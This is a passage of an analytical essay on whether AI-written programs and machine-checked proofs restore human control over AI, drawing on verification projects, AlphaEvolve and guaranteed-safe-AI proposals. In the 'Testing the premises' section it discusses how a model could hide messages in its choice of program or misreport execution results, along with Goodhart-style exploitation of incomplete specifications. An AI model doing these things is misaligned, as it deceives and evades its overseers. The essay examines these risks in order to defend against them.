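where "normally" means without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, which is a check that the programmers put in the code. The kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, checked every proof. The work took a few weeks, and Claude repaired bugs that it found on the way, some of which had gone undetected for years.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the result at 180 million lines, while Keles puts it at a billion. Either is too much for anyone to read, but Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody has to.

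The guarantee has limits besides the size of the input. It covers compiled programs for RISC-V, a processor design less common than x86, and assumes a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a particular model of Linux. It covers only the ways the entry points use each library, and an application might use a library in other ways. For libraries that needed repairs, it applies to the repaired code.

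It also covers only crashes and similar failures. An image library could turn every picture upside down without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs like this, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the original work on seL4 at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. People wrote those proofs, which establish that the kernel does what its specification requires and also cover several security theorems. That is far more than proving the kernel doesn't crash. The drop from 20 person-years to a few weeks shows how much less work proofs now take, but those few weeks did not produce 123 equivalents of seL4.

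A November 2026 project, described in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), used teams of agents to prove more demanding properties, about the security of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is that stealing a user's current keys doesn't reveal earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover a small program for one-to-one messaging built from Signal's library, not the whole library.

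| Project | What the proofs establish | Size of the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The kernel meets a full specification | 200,000 lines |
| 123 libraries | No crash or memory error at 239 entry points | 180 million lines, by Smith's count |
| Signal | Secrecy and authentication in one-to-one messaging | 6.5 million lines |

This progress was hard to predict from benchmarks. On 20 tasks from Verina, a benchmark of verified programming, Claude and OpenAI models released up to April 2026 passed tests more often than they produced proofs, typically by 75 percentage points or more. The autumn projects suggest that these scores understate what well-organised agents can now prove.

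### A steel mill that stopped rolling

Proofs can also cover programs that control machines. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues had a language model, mostly Gemini 2.5 Pro, write Python controllers for a simulated steel mill. A hot slab goes between rollers several times, and before each pass the controller decides how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll.

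The researchers translated each controller into constraints for the solver Z3. For all 174 controllers, Z3 proved three safety properties over the whole range of valid inputs:

- The controller never asks for a reduction that would make the steel thinner than the target.
- It never exceeds the permitted reduction for a pass.
- It never asks for a negative reduction.

The proofs cover cases where the controller returns a decision, so random tests were needed to check for crashes. The complete audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller.

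The best controller nevertheless got stuck on 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. On one, it had to roll a slab down to 2 mm and had reached 5.400015 mm. That left 3.400015 mm to remove, just over the 3.4 mm limit for a single pass, so the rule for finishing the job did not apply. Under another rule, the controller requested a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator treats any reduction below 1 mm as an empty pass, so the slab's thickness did not change, and the controller repeated the request until time ran out.

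The proofs were valid, but none of the three properties required progress, so a controller that never removed any steel would also have satisfied them. Siboni and colleagues note that one more line would have exposed the fault by requiring the controller to remove at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remained and the limit allowed it. The properties also covered the controller's commands but not their physical effects. Across 81 more familiar jobs, this controller exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 times for a simple hand-written controller.

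An early version of the audit tool produced invalid proofs for 63 controllers that the reduction varied correctly with the thickness of the steel. When the translator reached code it couldn't handle, it kept an old value, so Z3 was checking a reduction that never changed. After the repair, Z3 could not prove the property for any controller, and 13 controllers failed random tests of it. A solver's proof therefore depends on the software that translates the program for it, so that software belongs in the trusted base along with the solver.

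### Who writes the specification

If the same model writes the program and the specification, it can make the same mistake in both. A model that takes unsold rolls for extra stock might write the specification

∀t, p, u: rolls_sold(t, p, u) = t·p + u

and a program that adds them. The proof succeeds, and the answer for the bakery is still 325. The question of what the user meant has moved from the program to the specification.

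A coding agent wrote security software in SPARK, a language whose tools prove that programs obey their contracts. The agent put two inputs to a key calculation in the wrong order, but every proof still succeeded. The fault appeared only when the software tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent program.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that proofs have become easier to produce, so the bottleneck is now specifications, models and assumptions. They still think formalising code is valuable because it forces people and language models to reason explicitly about the code's behaviour, which exposes real bugs. In their view, a run led entirely by a language model can find bugs very effectively but doesn't yet establish that the code is correct.

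Some benchmarks require a model to prove that its specification is equivalent to a reference specification. Outside a benchmark there is usually no reference, since the model would not need to write a specification if one already existed. A person can still test the specification on known cases. The bakery specification fails the first case, because 12 · 24 + 37 is not 251. Testing a specification on bad programs also helps. If a specification for steel rolling accepts a controller that never rolls, it is missing a requirement.

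Specifications are often much easier to review than programs. Manna and Waldinger's two conditions for sorting are enough however complex the sorting program is. A compression library may run to thousands of lines, but a useful specification is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. A reviewer still has to notice that a library that left files unchanged would satisfy this specification. A specification can also be longer than its program. The program that returns the larger of two numbers takes one line, but its specification took three conditions. The 26,000 trusted lines in the Signal project are few compared with the proofs but still a lot to review.

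People can also review a specification once and reuse it. If a bank has specified that no withdrawal may exceed the customer's balance, a model can rewrite the withdrawal routine every week without anyone having to review the rule again, though each version needs a new proof. The rules for a processor apply to every program that runs on it. A review that would take too long for one program may be worthwhile when thousands depend on the same specification, but any mistake the reviewers miss then affects all of them.

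Proving some properties of a program requires no knowledge of what the user wants. Hardly anyone wants a program to read outside its own memory, so Anthropic and Theorem could prove much the same property for 123 libraries with very different purposes. Keles thinks such general properties are scarcer in software closer to the user, since nobody has a formula for a good interface. Keles also wants people to name the property they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". A model could prove, without asking the shop anything, that the shop's refund program never crashes and never refunds the same charge number twice. The shop has to decide whether a second €4 coffee on a different day counts as a duplicate, and somebody has to write that decision into the specification.

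## The argument that control is restored and the argument that opacity is moved

Once the shop has decided that a second €4 coffee on another day isn't a duplicate, a machine can check every later version of the refund program against that rule, whoever wrote the program. But someone first has to think of that case. The restoration argument relies on how well machines can check written rules, and the relocation argument on how much nobody has written down.

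### Four premises for restored control

The restoration argument needs four premises:

1. The model affects the world only through the artifact.
2. The artifact has a fixed meaning that anyone can look up.
3. A reliable check examines the artifact before it runs, or its actions while it runs, and stops whatever fails.
4. The check matches what people want.

If all four hold, people control what the system does without understanding the model, even if the model is careless or hostile.

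In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest version of this argument. They would let an AI system write a program and the proof that the program is safe, but not the software that checks the proof. One such checker is 300 lines of Python. They extend Necula's proof-carrying code to hardware, so that chips, drones and laboratory machines would execute only instructions that come with a valid proof. People would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them make it complete.

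They also argue that nothing else can guarantee control. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property of a program has no proof, some sequence of events violates it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find that sequence. This argument is sound but has two limits. Engineers who fail to find a proof can't tell whether one exists, and a proof applies to a mathematical description of the computer and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

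*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes that description a separate part of the design. In the systems it proposes, a world model predicts the effects of an action, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model. With a world model of the steel mill, for instance, the specification could limit the forces on the rollers as well as the controller's commands. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the AI.

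They also give a simple estimate of how much an imperfect world model weakens a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

### Objections to provable safety

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model and a specification only move the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used library for property-based testing, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. One example is the proposal that DNA synthesis machines should require a proof that a sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress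 in microbiology.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a material with a melting point of 60 degrees will not melt. A verifier could screen a virus without simulating a human body, by checking whether any of the virus's proteins would let it into a human cell and rejecting every sequence for which it could not rule this out. This would also block some useful gene therapies, and the co-author concedes that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. Proteins can do harm in other ways, so each kind of harm would need its own rule.

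The other defence in the reply is to watch for errors in the world model while the system runs. If the measurements differ from the predictions, a simpler backup controller takes over. The verifier then only has to prove that the backup could still recover over the next few steps, which avoids much of the decay in (1 − ε)ⁿ. But this works only if the backup is safe and the system detects the error in time to use it.

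The reply limits its claims to fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and says the approach is unlikely to produce safe chatbots. The research has also shifted towards software. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which employed Dalrymple, runs a programme on these ideas. ARIA (2025) said it chose new applications because feedback is faster in information technology and because long research tasks carried out by AI need good human oversight. ARIA (2026) now seeks proofs, for use in cyber defence, that a system's behaviour stays within its specification. That is a much more modest aim than proving DNA safe, and the autumn's proofs about software libraries and Signal suggest it is realistic.

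### Three premises for moved opacity

The relocation argument has three premises:

1. The model chooses which artifact to write.
2. The artifact does not explain that choice.
3. The checks on the artifact are partial, or models write them.

It concludes that people still have to trust the model for whatever the checks leave open.

Researchers who build such systems often accept much of this. Clark and Katz write that passing logic problems to a solver moves the potential for incorrect reasoning to the translation rather than eliminating it, so they built a check for translations. In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) regard code as the natural medium between a model and its tools because software can run it, inspect it and store its state. They also warn against confusing code with human intent or the model's internal reasoning.

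### Testing the premises

In many systems the model writes the reply as well as the program, so it can misreport what the executor returned. Designers can prevent this by having ordinary code deliver the result.

A model could also hide a message in its choice among acceptable programs, for instance in the order of the lines. If k programs pass the check and the model may also decline to answer, its choice can carry at most log₂(k + 1) bits of information. With a million acceptable programs, this is about 20 bits. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests demanding a proof that the solution is the only one, so that k is 1 and the model can convey at most one bit. This is the most direct reply to the premise that the model chooses the artifact, because the model can then choose only whether to answer.

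Most programs can be written in more than one way. For example, `12*24-37` and `24*12-37` both give 251. The difference doesn't matter if the executor returns only the result. A precise specification of the bakery's sales allows only one result, but a request to design a website allows countless results, and nobody could specify one of them exactly without doing most of the design.

A model-written program has a fixed meaning when Python, SQL or a logic solver interprets it, but not when the model itself executes some of the lines, as in Chain of Code. The meaning of a call such as `find("mug")` also depends on a detector's weights. A hidden change in a compiler can make the machine instructions differ from what the source code specifies, though engineers can now prove properties of those instructions directly.

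The check's reliability depends heavily on who or what performs it. People often approve code without comment, while a small proof checker examines every step. Runtime enforcement is also dependable if every action goes through it. These automated checks may cover little, but what they cover no longer depends on the model.

The premise that the check matches what people want has the weakest support. The controller that stopped rolling steel had passed all its proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge the problem of Goodhart's law, that a measurable stand-in for harm may track real harm well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a system optimises against it. A more capable model searches more thoroughly, so it is more likely to find whatever the specification left out.

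They answer that a safety specification need not capture everything people want. It can forbid certain outcomes and allow all others, as a withdrawal limit does. This makes the premise easier to satisfy but weakens the conclusion, because people have restricted the system without making sure that it does its job.

The premises of the relocation argument are harder to dispute. Tests with reworded requests can reveal what influences a model's choice, but no experiment has shown an artifact that explains why the model wrote it. How much these premises imply is still an open question. If a packet filter comes with a proof that it meets a computer's safety policy, the computer can check the proof and run the filter without any account of why its author wrote it that way. When a check is partial, the user has to trust the model only for what the check leaves out. But if a model also writes the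 check, as in the bakery specification that added the unsold rolls, even a complete proof may show nothing about whether the program does what the user meant.

### A rule for Google's data centres

The argument that control is restored is strongest when the model finishes writing the program before anyone uses it. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve produces programs this way. A user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and code that scores candidates. Language models propose changes, the scoring code runs each new version, and the best versions go into a database that the models use to propose further changes.

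An early version of AlphaEvolve worked on Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while most of its processors are idle, those processors go to waste. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that a job needs, and m the share of its free memory. The rule that AlphaEvolve found gives the machine the score

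S = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 20 cores and 10 GB free has c = 0.1 and m = 0.8 and scores about −9. Choosing the second machine would leave 18 cores with only 2 GB between them, so the rule avoids it.

A reader can see from the formula that the rule favours machines with plenty of room and a balance between the two resources. The published code calls c and m `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`, names that suggest what would be left over, although they measure what the job would use. Someone who trusted the names would think that the rule prefers machines the job nearly fills. A reader can also see from the formula that a job requesting no memory would cause a division by zero.

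The 2025 paper *AlphaEvolve* describes how Google tested the rule. Engineers developed it in a simulator using past workloads, compared it with the existing rule on recent data that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and then introduced it everywhere. Later measurements matched the simulator's results. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources and had been in use for over a year by May 2025, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

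Google's engineers also considered a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, which would have made each decision with a neural network. They preferred the formula because it performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. The section on scheduling gives no figures for the trained policy, so it is unclear how much better the formula performed.

The design limits the damage a bad formula could do. Borg first determines which machines can run a job, and the formula only ranks those machines. *AlphaEvolve* therefore calls the decisions effectively correct by construction. Even an absurd formula couldn't put a job on a machine without enough memory, though it could waste a lot of capacity.

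Nobody has to know why a language model proposed the term m/c. The formula doesn't show why these four equally weighted terms suit Google's workloads, but the tests and more than a year of use provide evidence that they do. Engineers can predict every score, trace a ranking to two ratios, and restore the old rule.

### Programs written once and programs written for every request

A program that people test, freeze and reuse differs from one that a model writes from scratch for each request, even if the code is identical. Once the program is frozen, the model is no longer part of the running system, so neither a misleading e-mail nor an update to the model can change the scheduling formula.

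Freezing a program also makes it practical to check it more thoroughly. Two working days of review, or 16 hours, come to less than 0.06 seconds per use if the program runs a million times. Nobody would spend that long reviewing a query that answers one question. AlphaEvolve achieved a 32% speedup in part of the code that runs language models. This code was going to run very often, so thorough checking made sense. Software compared every proposed change with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

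Tests of a frozen program are also evidence about the program that will run. If it gets 10,000 randomly chosen past cases right, its error rate on similar cases is probably below 0.03%, because a program with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. A team could also test 10,000 freshly written programs, but the result would be evidence about the model that wrote them. The model might misread the wording of the next request, and the user would receive an untested program.

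Frozen programs also have weaknesses, because they repeat any mistake every time they run and don't adapt when conditions change. AlphaEvolve fitted the scheduling rule to Google's workloads and capacity, so engineers have to keep measuring whether the rule still works. A model that writes new code can respond to situations its designers didn't plan for, as the robot agents could when they chose each call after seeing the result of the previous one.

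Many systems combine the two by letting a model write new calls to a reviewed tool or new programs that must obey a fixed rule. The user then gets some of the assurance of a frozen program for newly written code, but only for what the tool or rule covers.

### Four hard cases

The scheduling rule is short, designed software can run all of it, and its goal is measurable. Each of the following programs lacks one of these advantages. The table shows how much of each ability people keep.

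| Program | Predict | Restrict | Stop or correct | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a language model | The steps, but not the replies | Yes, if code limits the replies and their effects | Can stop it, but can edit only the code | As far as the reply |
| Trains a network | The training steps, but not the network's behaviour | Only by checking the network's outputs | Can stop it, but usually has to retrain | As far as the training run |
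| Has 100,000 lines | Only what tests or proofs cover | Yes | Yes, with a risk of new faults | To a line, with effort |
| Is correct for the wrong goal | Yes | Only if a rule covers the mistake | Yes, once someone notices | To the specification or the request |

Suppose the refund program uses a language model to judge whether two purchases are really the same one. The code can accept only "yes" or "no", treat any other reply as "no", and stop after 40 refunds. Each reply then carries one bit, and the limit on refunds caps the damage. The argument that control is restored therefore still holds for the limits the code sets. But the code doesn't contain the rule that decides who gets a refund, so the argument that opacity is moved applies to the program itself as well as to the model that wrote it.

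The same thing can happen in a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications that have a logical overall structure but use neural networks to recognise things like people or injuries. A proof that a robot never moves while the network detects a person nearby is only as good as the network's detection. They place such specifications at level 4 on a scale from 0 to 7, below those that people have audited in full.

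A program that trains a network may be short and clear, but reading it reveals very little about what the network will do. This is Creel's distinction between the learning algorithm and the algorithm that the network learns. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the agent helped to improve a network that proposes settings for electricity grids, raising the share of workable solutions from 14% to over 88%. Someone who read the improved code could not tell which grids the network would still fail on. But engineers can test each proposed setting against the equations that govern the grid. The setting is then an artifact in its own right, and control depends on checking it because checking the training program isn't enough.

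Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid this case by using networks only to discover algorithms. They argue that networks are powerful because they learn easily, and that once training has found a good algorithm, conventional code can run it just as well. An AI could write the code, or interpretability tools could extract it from the weights. Hatfield-Dodds replies that explicit software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so some risky networks will remain in use. The scheduling formula supports Tegmark and Omohundro's argument for a problem with two quantities, but it doesn't show that conventional code can recognise a mug in a photograph as well as a network can. The language models that write all these programs also still run as networks.

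When a program has 100,000 lines, people no longer benefit from being able to read its code, as with the climate models Creel discusses. According to ARIA, AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and people's ability to verify it has not kept up.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose proving the properties of each function separately and then combining the proofs. If the number of possible proofs doubles with each added symbol, a search for one proof of length 2n has to consider up to 2²ⁿ candidates, while two searches for proofs of length n consider up to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 20, dividing the proof reduces the maximum from about a trillion candidates to about two million. A person or model has to find a useful place to divide the proof, and the functions' specifications have to fit together. A sandbox or a limit on withdrawals works the same way whether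 the program has six lines or 100,000.

The hardest case for the restoration argument is when a model writes a correct program for the wrong goal, because nothing in the program is faulty. A person can predict, trace and correct `12*24+37`, but this is useful only if they have realised that the answer is wrong.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts worked hard over many months to discover hidden constraints and scoring that would lead to valid solutions. Early results helped them see what they had failed to specify. This supports the restoration argument in one respect, since running a program can expose a bad goal. The study also shows that people still have much to do when a machine writes the programs.

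### The same opacity or a smaller one

Defenders of the restoration argument can accept that the model's choice remains opaque but still claim a large gain. If a network decides directly, every decision depends on its weights, and Anthropic's researchers needed hours to analyse even a short prompt. If the model writes an artifact instead, people can ask narrower questions that a machine can often answer in seconds, such as whether a program reads outside its memory or whether a formula beats the old one. An opaque system can acceptably carry out a difficult search when its result is easy to check, and if the problem has only one solution, the system has almost no influence over what happens.

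They can add that people have always relied on opaque authors. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that human brains are opaque too, yet scientists can write what they know about falling objects as equations that others use. Nobody has to examine a scientist's brain to test such an equation. Google's engineers now apply the same standard to machines, and built one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs into their next chips even though Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called it counterintuitive.

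Defenders of the relocation argument can accept all of this and reply that the opacity has moved to the most important decision, which is what to do. Programs are easy to check when people have stated their requirements precisely. The model's choices matter most when the requirements are vague or incomplete, for example in how it reads "only members may enter" or handles a broken connection halfway through a withdrawal. As models make fewer errors of syntax and arithmetic, a larger share of the remaining errors will be of this kind, which no interpreter reports. The comparison with human authors also has limits, because a colleague can usually be held responsible for an ambiguous line and doesn't write thousands of programs an hour.

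They can also question whether the artifact will remain a separate thing that people check before use. Hatfield-Dodds observes that anyone can turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop that repeatedly asks it for the best next action and sends the answer to a robot. Each action may pass its check while the whole sequence has a result that no rule covers. A runtime monitor can check whole sequences, but only against rules that somebody thought to write.

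The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much work it takes to check a program. For the scheduling formula, Google could define success as less wasted capacity and measure it across its data centres, so not knowing how the formula was produced does it very little harm. A manager who asks once how much customer 7 has spent has no simulator or second set of accounts to check the answer against. Checking whether the query counted an order twice may take longer than adding up the orders by hand.
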